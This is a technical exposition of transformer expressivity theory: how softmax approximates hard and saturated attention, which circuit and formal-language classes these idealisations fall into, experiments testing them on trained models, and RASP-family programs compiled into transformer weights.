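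Layer normalisation can magnify a small difference. It turns the vector $(x, -x)$ into $(1, -1)$ for any positive $x$, however small. In real models, the small constant that prevents division by zero limits this magnification.

A shrinking margin may be harmless at the end of a model, where only the sign of the output matters. Inside a model it is a problem, because a later layer that needs a clear 0 or 1 can't use two values that are almost the same.

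These concessions are only necessary if the model has to work at every length. For any maximum length $N$, a fixed set of weights can be enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a head retrieving a 0 or a 1 is off by at most ¼ if its queries are multiplied by $\ln(8N)/g$. With a gap of $g = 1$, that factor is about 9 for 1,000 tokens and about 16 for a million. The paper also notes that softmax becomes exactly saturated if the exponentials of the lower scores are small enough to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this takes a gap of roughly 90 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers. The largest spread in Gemma 2B is far smaller than that.

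The scaling factor is much larger if the gap shrinks as the input gets longer. In one construction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), each position has to find the most recent non-blank symbol, and the gap between neighbouring positions is proportional to $1/N$. For a five-state automaton and an input of 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 11,300.

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) built a working model of this fixed-length kind. It writes out a step-by-step search to decide whether a logical formula with up to 20 variables has a solution. Although it runs on ordinary softmax, it made no mistakes on 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each. Softmax errors prevent the same weights from solving larger formulas. Similarly, the guarantee for a construction in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) carries over from saturated attention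 to softmax only up to a certain input length.

### Correcting errors between layers

Small errors normally build up from one layer to the next. But if a head retrieves values from a small set, the MLP after it can remove the error completely by rounding the head's output to the nearest value in that set.

*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) uses this in a model that checks nested brackets. With values of −1, 0 and 1, the exact value is recoverable once the target position has more than 2/3 of the weight. If the target has weight $a$, the other positions can lower a 1 to $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$ at worst, and can raise a 0 to at most $1 - a$. These bounds are equal at $a = 2/3$, so above that weight the output for a 1 is always larger than the output for a 0. For $V$ evenly spaced values, the same reasoning gives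 a threshold of $1 - 1/V$, which is 50% for two values and 90% for ten.

For yes-or-no values, two ReLUs are enough to do the snapping:

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)$$

This function is exactly 0 for inputs up to ¼ and exactly 1 from ¾ upwards. In the comma example, a retrieved value of 0.95 becomes 1, so the next layer receives the same number as under hard attention. In path analysis, an approximate path can therefore become exact. The error $\eta$ returns to zero after each snap, so the margins don't have to increase with depth.

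Snapping can't be used for saturated attention in general, because averages over varying numbers of positions can take too many different values. Yang, Chiang and colleagues instead bound the error in each layer's output. One part is new leakage, proportional to $n e^{-g/T}$. The other is the error from earlier layers multiplied by a factor that includes $1/T$, since errors in the scores change a sharper head's output more. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first part and magnifies the second. They show that a low enough temperature still keeps the total error small, with $1/T$ on the order of $\frac{1}{g}\log\frac{n}{g}$ if the embeddings have a fixed maximum size. The constant factor in this expression grows exponentially with the number of layers.

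### Near-ties

All of these results weaken as the gap shrinks. With two positions, the higher-scoring one gets 99% of the weight only if its score is ahead by $4.6\,T$. Halving the temperature halves the range of score gaps over which the head blends the two positions, but no positive temperature eliminates it. As the lead changes from one position to the other, softmax passes through every intermediate mixture of the two, whereas a hard head jumps between them.

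Softmax splits weight equally between positions with exactly tied scores, as saturated attention does. The difficulty in imitating saturated attention is to also give all the weight to the higher-scoring position when two scores differ by a very small amount.

Because tokens are discrete, there is a smallest possible gap between unequal scores at each input length, but it can be tiny. Heads often compute averages, which produce fractions such as 1/999 and 1/1,000 that differ by only about one millionth. A head that uses these fractions as scores would need to multiply them by more than 11 million to keep its leakage under 1% over 1,000 positions. According to Yang, Chiang and colleagues, simulating programs in S-RASP, a relative of RASP, involves gaps on the order of $1/n^3$, so the required scaling is on the order of $n^3 \log n$, or billions for 1,000 tokens.

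### Attention with exact zeros

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can ignore positions completely. Entmax gives position $i$ the weight

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\; (\alpha - 1)s_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant above 1 and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Positions whose scaled score is below the threshold get a weight of exactly zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax. Unlike hard attention, it is differentiable, so ordinary training methods work.

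The formula implies that a single top position gets all the weight whenever the gap is at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$, regardless of the number of other positions. For $\alpha = 1.5$ the required gap is 2, so the scores 3, 1, 1, 0 from the first example give exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), and the scores 3, 7, 4, 7 give exactly (0, ½, 0, ½), as under saturated attention. Near-ties remain blended, so scores of 3 and 2.9 give weights of 0.54 and 0.46.

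Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that entmax can avoid dispersion even with bounded scores. Adding a low-scoring token leaves the existing weights unchanged, whereas under softmax every new token takes some weight from the others. Entmax attention can still spread out if more and more positions score close to the top. They therefore also propose an adaptive version, which multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the input length and that each head learns.

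They tested small models on a recall task, in which the model has to find the values that belong to given keys. The training inputs had 64 tokens. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and had them retrieve a hidden passkey from a longer text. Scalable softmax, in the table below, is softmax with logarithmic scaling:

| Method | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Passkey, 16,000 tokens |
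|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Scalable softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

The scaling matters as well as the exact zeros, since plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 16,384 tokens. The advantage varies by task. On reversing a sequence four times longer than in training, adaptive entmax scored 96.4% and softmax 0%. On copying at 64 times the training length, however, scalable softmax did best. All the methods failed to sort sequences eight times longer than those in training. On a harder passkey test at 8,000 tokens, adaptive entmax had the highest score, but it was only 25.4%.

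Entmax is also useful for path analysis because its support, unlike that of softmax, changes from input to input and can serve as a case split. If the support is a single position, the head is an exact copy and the affine analysis of hard attention applies. If it contains several positions, their weights still vary with the scores. For $\alpha = 2$ the weights are affine in the scores, which are products of queries and keys, and the head multiplies these weights by the values, so the output of a first-layer head on such a path is a cubic function of the embeddings. The degree rises with each further layer.

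## What hard and saturated attention can compute, and whether trained models agree

Softmax can closely imitate hard or saturated attention, with trade-offs, but that doesn't show that trained models work this way. One test is to compare what each idealisation can compute with what trained models learn to do. If trained transformers reliably solve a problem that no hard-attention transformer can solve, they must be using something that hard attention leaves out. If they fail at a problem that an idealised transformer can solve, the evidence against the idealisation is weaker, because training may have missed the solution.

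Theorists usually pose these problems as formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of correctly matched brackets. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others, using the same weights for all lengths. Strobl and colleagues point out that fixing a maximum length would make every language finite and erase many of the differences between them.

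### Star-free languages, AC⁰ and TC⁰

A star-free language is a set of strings that can be built from single symbols by merging sets, joining strings end to end, and taking complements (all the strings outside a set). For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are the strings of a's and b's that start with a, end with b, and never contain aa or bb. The even-length strings of a's don't form one, because recognising them requires tracking whether the length so far is odd or even. Roughly, star-free languages can be used to specify the order of events but not periodic counting. Correctly matched brackets are star-free if the nesting depth has a limit.

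AC⁰ and TC⁰ come from circuit theory, where each input length has its own circuit of logic gates. AC⁰ circuits use NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that can have any number of inputs. The number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length, and the depth stays constant. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so the comparison is natural. AC⁰ includes all star-free languages, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that it doesn't include parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) or majority (whether most of its bits are 1s).

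TC⁰ adds a threshold gate, which checks whether at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. One such gate computes majority. To compute parity, a circuit checks, for each odd $k$, whether exactly $k$ bits are 1 (at least $k$, but not at least $k+1$), then combines the results with an OR.

| Language | Star-free | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets nested at most two deep | yes | yes | yes |
| Strings of a's with even length | no | yes | yes |
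| Brackets nested to any depth | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

### The limits of hard attention

Hao and colleagues prove that hard-attention transformers can only recognise languages in AC⁰. This holds for any vectors, scores and per-position functions, as long as each head selects one position.

The proof replaces every vector with a short record of where it came from. At the start, a position's record holds its symbol, its position number and the length of the text. After a layer, it holds the position's own previous record plus one more for each head, because a hard head copies only one record. For a string of 1,000 bits, the first record takes 22 bits. After two layers of one head each, it takes 88 bits, far fewer than the input.

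In general, the length of each record grows with the logarithm of the input length, so a lookup table of polynomial size can compute any function of the records, including the attention scores. To find the position that attention selects, the circuit compares all pairs of scores in parallel and uses an AND gate to check whether a position won every comparison. Each layer of the transformer therefore adds only a constant depth. The argument fails for saturated attention because an average can depend on any subset of the positions, which gives it too many possible values for a short record.

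Hard attention can still compute a good deal, including whether a string is a palindrome. Hao and colleagues construct a model that does this with two layers and one head per layer. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror position and marks whether the two symbols differ. In the second, an end marker attends to a position marked as different, if there is one. On the string abcca, positions 2 and 4 hold b and c, so the model finds a mismatch and rejects the string.

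An upper bound like AC⁰ rules out some computations but doesn't establish that a model can do all the others. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives an exact characterization of the languages recognized by models without position encodings. These models get position information only from strict masking, which lets a position attend to earlier positions but not to itself.

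Without position encodings, the number of different vectors in the model is finite, however long the text is. For example, two symbols give two input vectors. A layer with one head combines each vector with one selected vector, or with none at the first position, so it can produce at most 2 × 3 = 6 different vectors, and the next layer at most 6 × 7 = 42. A fixed list of yes-or-no properties can therefore describe all the vectors. In these terms, a head that breaks ties to the right finds the latest earlier position with some property $S$ and reads whether that position also has a property $V$.

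Linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events, can express the same lookup with its operator "since". The formula "(not $S$) since ($S$ and $V$)" means that $S$ and $V$ both held at some earlier position and that $S$ has not held after it. Logicians already knew that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages. The translation can make the description exponentially larger, because the formula has no query and must list separately each condition that a query might look for.

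To check brackets nested at most two deep, such a model marks every adjacent pair `()`, ignores the marked brackets, and checks that the remaining ones alternate between opening and closing. In `(())(()())`, it marks three pairs, which leaves `()()`, so the string is valid.

The exact result depends on the architecture. Yang and colleagues show that letting positions attend to themselves makes the models weaker, and that adding layers always makes them stronger. Adding a form of sinusoidal position encoding extends the class to all regular languages in AC⁰, including the language of even-length strings of a's. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

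*Unique Hard Attention* shows that the direction of tie-breaking also matters. If all earlier positions tie, a rightmost head reads the symbol just before the current one, while a leftmost head always reads the first symbol. Without position encodings, no leftmost head can read the previous symbol at every position. Position 1 would have to match when position 2 attends to it, and it would then remain the leftmost match for all later positions. Rightmost heads can imitate a leftmost head in two steps. The first head marks every position that has a match before it, and the second selects the only unmarked match.

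With only leftmost tie-breaking, the models correspond to a weaker temporal logic that can express "at some earlier position" but not "since". Li and Cotterell show that softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits per value and no position encodings have the same expressive power. *Unique Hard Attention* suggests that this limitation explains why transformers struggle with tasks that require recalling the most recent value written to a memory. Most practical models do have position encodings, which can favour recent positions, so Li and Cotterell's theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

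### Majority with one saturated head

A saturated head can compute majority if its queries are all zero, so that all $n$ positions tie. Give each 1 the value +1 and each 0 the value −1. The head then outputs

$$\frac{(\text{number of 1s}) - (\text{number of 0s})}{n}$$

which is positive exactly when the 1s are in the majority. For 11010, the output is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2.

A hard head can't compute majority. If the model reads its answer from an end marker after the bits, some bit value at some position would get the highest score from that marker. When that position has that value, the head selects it whatever the other bits are, so the head's output doesn't depend on them, but the majority does. In a one-layer model with $H$ heads, fixing $H$ bits this way makes the model's answer independent of the rest, so the model must make mistakes on strings of more than $2H$ bits. For deeper models,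 the AC⁰ theorem gives the same conclusion once the strings are long enough.

Merrill and colleagues prove that saturated attention stays within TC⁰. They assume that numbers are floats, meaning fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and that no per-position function produces an output much longer than its input. The number of bits in each vector then grows with the logarithm of the input length, so lookup tables work as before. The only new operation is adding $n$ short numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth.

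The restriction to floats is essential. Suppose the model could use any fraction, and each position had its own prime p and added 1/p to a sum if it held a 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the string 101 would give 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The prime factors of the denominator are 2 and 5, so the first and third positions hold a 1. A single number would then store the whole input, and an arbitrary function of that number could recognise any language.

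Later work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that softmax transformers also stay within TC⁰ if their precision grows logarithmically with input length. With a fixed number of bits, a weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough, so the model can no longer count over the whole text. Saturated attention is therefore more expressive than hard attention in some theorems, but only as expressive as leftmost hard attention in others, which assume fixed precision.

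Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on majority, using strings that averaged about 50 bits, and tested them on strings that averaged up to 250. Models without position encodings generalised best, and those with sinusoidal encodings did worst. By the argument above, a one-layer hard-attention model would need at least 125 heads to be correct on every 250-bit string.

### Testing seven theories on trained models

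*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compares seven theories on 19 tasks. Three are the classes Star-free, AC⁰ and TC⁰. A fourth is C-RASP, a language for programs that can combine positions only by counting earlier ones that satisfy a condition. MPC treats positions as machines that exchange messages, BAPO limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part, and Sensitivity measures how often flipping one input bit changes the answer. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard. Where the literature had no classification, the researchers proved one or derived it from a standard conjecture.

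They then ran three kinds of experiment:

- **Same length as in training.** They trained small transformers with four layers of four heads from scratch, on inputs of size 8 to 256 and with up to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs succeeded at size 256.
- **Longer than in training.** They trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, with three model sizes and nine kinds of position encoding. One trained model had to succeed at every tested size.
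- **Pretrained models.** They gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

For most tasks, a model succeeded if it reached 90% accuracy on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0%. For majority at size 256, that means getting about 95% of answers correct. This standard is looser than the one in the theorems, which are about models that never make a mistake.

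The table shows how many predictions matched the results. The last row, added here for comparison, gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Prediction | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer (16 tasks) | Pretrained (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP does best among the theories and is the only one of these four to beat the constant guess in both experiments with small models. All nine of TC⁰'s errors in the first column are tasks it classifies as easy but the models failed to learn. We would expect this from an upper bound, because "easy" there only means that the theorem doesn't rule the task out.

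No theory predicts the pretrained models' results better than a constant guess. Without reasoning, these models succeeded at only two kinds of task, both of which amount to spotting a single item in a list. They failed at majority and at looking up a symbol by its position, which the small models learned. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. The pretrained models' failures therefore reflect their training and the single-pass format more than the limits of what attention can express.

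### Majority and induction

The small transformers learned majority, and some models trained on strings of at most 32 bits succeeded at 256. Majority is neither star-free nor in AC⁰, so the results that place hard attention in those classes would lead us to expect failure. Success at 256 bits doesn't contradict those results, since they concern all lengths and a large enough hard-attention model could handle any fixed length. But a method that worked only for short strings would be unlikely to work on strings eight times longer, whereas averaging over all positions works at any length the model's precision allows.

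Brackets of a single type give weaker evidence of the same kind. Hard attention cannot handle unlimited nesting, but C-RASP can, by counting opening and closing brackets. One of the 27 configurations, a model without position encodings, generalised to 256 pairs of brackets in one of its five runs. Oddly, no configuration generalised that far on brackets with limited nesting, which should be easy according to every applicable theory.

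C-RASP fails on one-hop induction, in which the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. For the sequence d a b c a, the answer is b. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in pretrained language models of many sizes. Hard attention can do it easily because it can select the right position directly. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP can't, because a program for the task would make it possible to detect two b's in a row while ignoring any number of filler symbols between them, which earlier work had shown C-RASP programs can't do.

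Small transformers nevertheless learned one-hop induction, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to length 256. Models did substantially worse on many tasks when they were trained with queries and keys fixed at zero, which makes every head average uniformly, as in C-RASP. Even ordinary transformers learned to chain two hops only at length 8 and never learned to chain three, although hard attention can express both.

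Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a faithful theory needs attention that is both soft and dependent on content. Saturated attention has both properties in a discrete form, since it can average over all positions for majority and select one position for induction. Neither result is therefore evidence against it. Saturated attention was also not among the theories tested, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what it can compute. The experiments measured what the models can do, which does not show that their attention is saturated, because a model could learn both tasks with softmax weights that are far from saturated.

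In path analysis, the uniform head that computes majority adds no branches. The decision comes later, when the model checks the sign of the average. An induction head, by contrast, selects different positions on different inputs, so each selection is a branch.

### The cost of replacing retrieval with counting

Under certain assumptions about rounding, every C-RASP program has an equivalent softmax transformer without position encodings, and every such transformer has an equivalent C-RASP program. This equivalence does not limit the size of the program or transformer, so it need not conflict with the results on induction. The known translation from transformers to programs produces exponentially larger programs, and Altabaa and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable.

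Their task is a lookup in a small database. The keys are all the strings of $m$ bits, so there are $L = 2^m$ of them, and each comes with a value of +1 or −1. After the whole database, the model sees one key and has to return its value. The theorem has three parts:

- One softmax head can solve the task with vectors of $m + 2$ numbers.
- Every C-RASP program for it needs at least $L/\log_2(L+1)$ different counts.
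- A transformer with only uniform attention, $D$ layers and $p$ bits per number needs vectors whose length is at least proportional to $2^m/(D(p+m))$.

For $m = 10$, the softmax head needs 12 numbers per vector and the program needs at least 103 counts. For $m = 20$, the head needs 22 numbers per vector and the program needs more than 52,000 counts.

The lower bound for programs follows from a counting argument. Until the query arrives, any value could be the one needed, so the program's counts have to distinguish all $2^L$ ways of filling in the values. Each count is a whole number from 0 to $L$, so $s$ counts have at most $(L+1)^s$ combinations. Therefore $(L+1)^s$ must be at least $2^L$, which gives the bound.

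The softmax head avoids the problem by comparing the query with each key. If each bit is +1 or −1, the dot product is $m$ for the matching key and at most $m - 2$ for any other. For $m = 10$, multiplying the scores by 1.4 is enough to give the matching item more weight than all the others combined, so the sign of the output is correct. A hard head would select only the matching item.

Altabaa and colleagues observed the same gap when they trained softmax and uniform-attention models on these tasks. The gap matters for analysing transformers as programs, because translating a single attention head into a language that can only count may produce an exponentially long program.

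### Parity and the limits of correct predictions

Small transformers failed to learn parity, as Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict. This could be read as support for those theories, and Yang and colleagues list it among the reasons to consider hard attention realistic. Softmax transformers can be constructed to compute parity in theory, but models don't learn to do so in practice, and hard-attention transformers can't compute it at all.

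The training records suggest instead that the models failed because of an obstacle in optimisation. With 8-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the models from the five runs got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples right, when guessing would give 50%. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, so a lookup table would have been enough. No theory in the comparison rules out such a table, because the limits on parity apply only when the string length is unbounded.

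Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity, the average number of bits whose flip changes the output, comes closest to the real mechanism. For strings of length $n$, it is $n$ for parity, because flipping any bit changes the parity, but only about $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, because a single bit matters only when the count is close to a tie. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must have weights at a sharp, isolated point in weight space, where small changes ruin the result. Training is unlikely to find such a point. Consistent with this, the models could learn the parity of two or three fixed positions, where most bits don't matter, although at sizes of 64 and above at most one run in 25 succeeded.

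A similar problem affects checking whether a list of graph edges contains a given edge. This task is hard under both the star-free and C-RASP theories, and the models failed it when they received feedback only on the final answer. But when the query came before the list and the models received feedback on every edge, small transformers learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. So the totals of 15 and 16 correct predictions for these two theories include at least two tasks, parity and edge lookup, that the models probably failed for reasons unrelated to what attention can express.

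## RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them

RASP is a small programming language for writing readable descriptions of how a transformer solves a task. A theorem can prove that such a transformer exists without providing one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed each RASP operation to correspond to a part of a transformer, so a program also describes a network. Compilers can now generate that network's weights from the program, and its attention is effectively discrete.

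### The language

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one entry per position of the input. A program starts with two of them, `tokens` and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others with these operations:

- An elementwise operation, such as `indices + 1` or `tokens == "x"`, works on each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition. It returns a selector, which is a grid with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. An entry is true if the condition holds for that pair.
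- `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values. For each row, it averages the values in the selected columns, or returns a default such as 0 if there are none.
- `selector_width` counts the selected columns in each row.

This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
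```

The condition `<=` makes each position select itself and everything before it. On the input x a c x a, the variables take these values:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | x | a | c | x | a |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Selected by `prevs` | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
| `frac` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

RASP has no loops, and every input goes through the same operations in the same order. Only the contents of the selectors and the results of elementwise conditions vary, so these play the role that branches play in an ordinary program. Since `prevs` compares nothing but indices, it is the same for all inputs of a given length and adds no branches. A program that sorts distinct numbers is different:

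```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target  = selector_width(smaller)
sorted  = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For the input 30, 10, 20, `target` is 2, 0, 1, because two numbers are smaller than 30, none is smaller than 10, and one is smaller than 20. Each position then copies the number whose target equals its index, which gives 10, 20, 30. The positions selected in this last step depend on the order of the input, so the 120 possible orders of five distinct numbers produce 120 different selection patterns.

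### Selectors and saturated attention

Aggregating over a selector is the same as saturated attention over the selected positions. If an attention head scores every selected position 1 and every other position 0, the selected positions tie for the highest score, so saturated attention averages their values. At index 3 in the table, four positions tie and the output is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. If a row selects exactly one position, as in the last step of the sorting program, hard attention gives the same result.

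The match fails when a row selects nothing. All positions then tie at 0, so saturated attention averages over the whole text instead of returning the default. A compiler needs some extra mechanism to handle this case.

RASP also uses only part of what saturated attention can do. Each entry of a selector is a yes-or-no condition on one pair of positions, so a program can't directly select the best match among several candidates. Weiss and colleagues note that their preferred solution for checking two types of brackets needs an additional operator for this. The restriction is convenient for path analysis, which doesn't have to account for comparisons between competing scores.

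A RASP program also implies how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained softmax transformers of the implied sizes on eight tasks, and the best model exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of them. On reversing a string, average accuracy fell from 99.9% with the two layers the program implies to 23.1% with one. The learned attention clearly matched the program's selectors on only one task, counting how often each token occurs, and partly matched them on reversing.

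### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard decoder without layer normalisation. The user specifies a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so Tracr can compute a finite set of values that each variable might take.

Tracr stores most variables as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 everywhere else. It stores numbers that a head needs to average in a single dimension instead. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, and nothing else writes to them. The compiled fraction program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac`.

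One-hot vectors make selectors easy to build. If $e_i$ is the one-hot vector for the query's value and $e_j$ the one for the key's value, then the product $e_i^\top A e_j$ picks out the entry of the matrix $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The query-key matrix can therefore be a plain table of the condition. For the selector `prevs` on three positions, it is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

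The head averages values that a second matrix copies into the output variable's dimensions. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables when their inputs and outputs are one-hot and as piecewise linear approximations when they are numerical.

Tracr then assigns each operation to a layer so that it runs after the operations it depends on. The fraction program has to compute `is_x` in an MLP before a head can average it, but each transformer layer applies attention before its MLP. The compiled model therefore has two layers, and the first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing.

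Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 to make softmax behave like saturated attention. It also puts a special token at the beginning of every input to handle rows that select nothing. This token's score is ½ before the multiplication and 50 after it, while selected positions end up with 100 and the rest with 0. If a row selects anything, the selected positions score 50 more than the special token. If it selects nothing, the special token scores 50 more than every other position, and the head reads a neutral value from it.

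A position that trails by 50 gets a weight smaller by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Even with a million positions, less than one part in $10^{15}$ of the weight would go to trailing positions. No input can produce a smaller gap, because the scores only take these three values. Path conditions with a safety margin therefore cover every input of a compiled model.

`selector_width` uses a variation in which the special token gets the same score as the selected positions. If that token has value 1 and all other positions have value 0, a row with $w$ selected positions outputs $x = 1/(w+1)$. An MLP then computes the count $w$ as $1/x - 1$. For example, three selected positions give $x = 0.25$, and the MLP computes $1/0.25 - 1 = 3$.

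But some selectors do not fit into one head. RASP lets programmers join two selectors with "or". Adding their query-key matrices gives a score of 2 to positions that meet both conditions and 1 to positions that meet only one. After the multiplication, these scores become 200 and 100, so nearly all the weight goes to positions that meet both. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other query-key matrix solves this in general when the two selectors use separate variables. A programmer can avoid this by first combining the two variables into one, but if each has ten values, the combined variable needs a one-hot vector of length 100.

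### B-RASP, C-RASP and RASP-L

Several later dialects restrict RASP, and they differ in the kind of attention they assume. B-RASP, which Yang and colleagues used as an intermediate step in their proof about star-free languages, assumes hard attention. All its variables are true or false. An attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and reads a true-or-false value there, or returns a default if there is none. This is equivalent to a chain of if-statements. With rightmost selection among earlier positions, the chain checks the previous position, then the one before it, and so on until the condition holds. Any B-RASP program compiles into a hard-attention transformer with masking, and any such transformer translates back into B-RASP.

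C-RASP takes nearly the opposite approach. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, wanted a dialect that compiles exactly into softmax attention at every input length, without Tracr's maximum. Since softmax is exactly uniform when all scores are equal, they kept only the operation that uniform attention provides, which is to count the positions up to the current one that meet a condition. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts, take the larger or smaller of two, choose between them with a condition, and combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not". This program checks whether brackets of one type balance:

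```
opens(i)      = number of "(" up to i
closes(i)     = number of ")" up to i
violation(i)  = closes(i) > opens(i)
violations(i) = number of positions up to i with a violation
balanced(i)   = (violations(i) = 0) and (opens(i) = closes(i))
```

The program accepts a string if `balanced` is true at the last position. The string `())(` has as many opening as closing brackets, but the program rejects it:

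| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `violation` | no | no | yes | no |
| `violations` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `balanced` | no | yes | no | no |

In the compiled transformer, a uniform head can only average, so at position $i$ it produces the count divided by $i + 1$ (the extra 1 is for a beginning-of-sequence token). Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing the fractions is equivalent to comparing the counts. Unequal fractions can differ by as little as $1/(i+1)$, which shrinks as the text gets longer, but layer normalisation can scale the difference back to full size. The bracket program needs two layers because one count depends on the result of another.

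Because uniform heads add no branches, all the branching in a compiled C-RASP program is in the comparisons and the conditions built from them. But uniform heads are also weak at retrieval, the same weakness that rules out induction. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of strings that end in a b followed by any number of e's. B-RASP handles this in one operation, by finding the rightmost symbol that isn't an e and checking whether it is a b. The paper's version of C-RASP can also count within a fixed window of recent positions, but that isn't enough here because the run of e's can be longer than any window. The paper also presents the first automatic checker for C-RASP programs.

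Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) designed RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, to contain only programs they expected transformers to learn easily. It keeps the original language's averaging and adds minimum and maximum. Values are small whole numbers, and programs can compare two indices or step to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with indices. RASP-L assumes exactly saturated attention, so the paper's definition of a transformer allows infinite weights, which stop softmax from dispersing on long inputs.

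They conjecture that a transformer tends to achieve length generalisation on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at all lengths and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that only work on short inputs. In their experiments, models that learned to copy strings of up to 40 distinct tokens also copied strings of 50 perfectly. This task has a short program because one-hop induction can find each next token. When the strings contained only two different symbols, the models did not generalise to longer strings, because they would have needed index arithmetic to track their position.

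Parity has no short RASP-L program, and models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. A short program does exist for a version of the task in which the model outputs a running result after each 1, with markers to help it track its position. In most runs with training lengths above 35, models trained on this version solved strings of length 50 perfectly.

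Zhou and colleagues present RASP-L as a tool for prediction and do not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones. Their experiments, like the comparison of seven theories, measured what models can do, so they are weak evidence about whether attention is saturated.

### Compiled models as test cases

Tracr models show that a softmax transformer can implement discrete routing. They also give interpretability researchers a known correct answer, which trained models lack. Researchers can run a tool designed to find a network's algorithm on a compiled model and compare its output with the source program. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs with their compiled weights for this purpose.

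These weights are very different from those of trained models. Most of them are zero, and each dimension of the residual stream has one known meaning, whereas trained networks usually pack many features into overlapping directions. To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to translate between the large and small spaces whenever a layer reads or writes. The training objective rewarded correct outputs and intermediate results close to those of the original model.

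The fraction program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model kept `is_x` and `frac` mostly separate, dropped the dimensions for irrelevant letters, and stored the position codes in overlapping directions.

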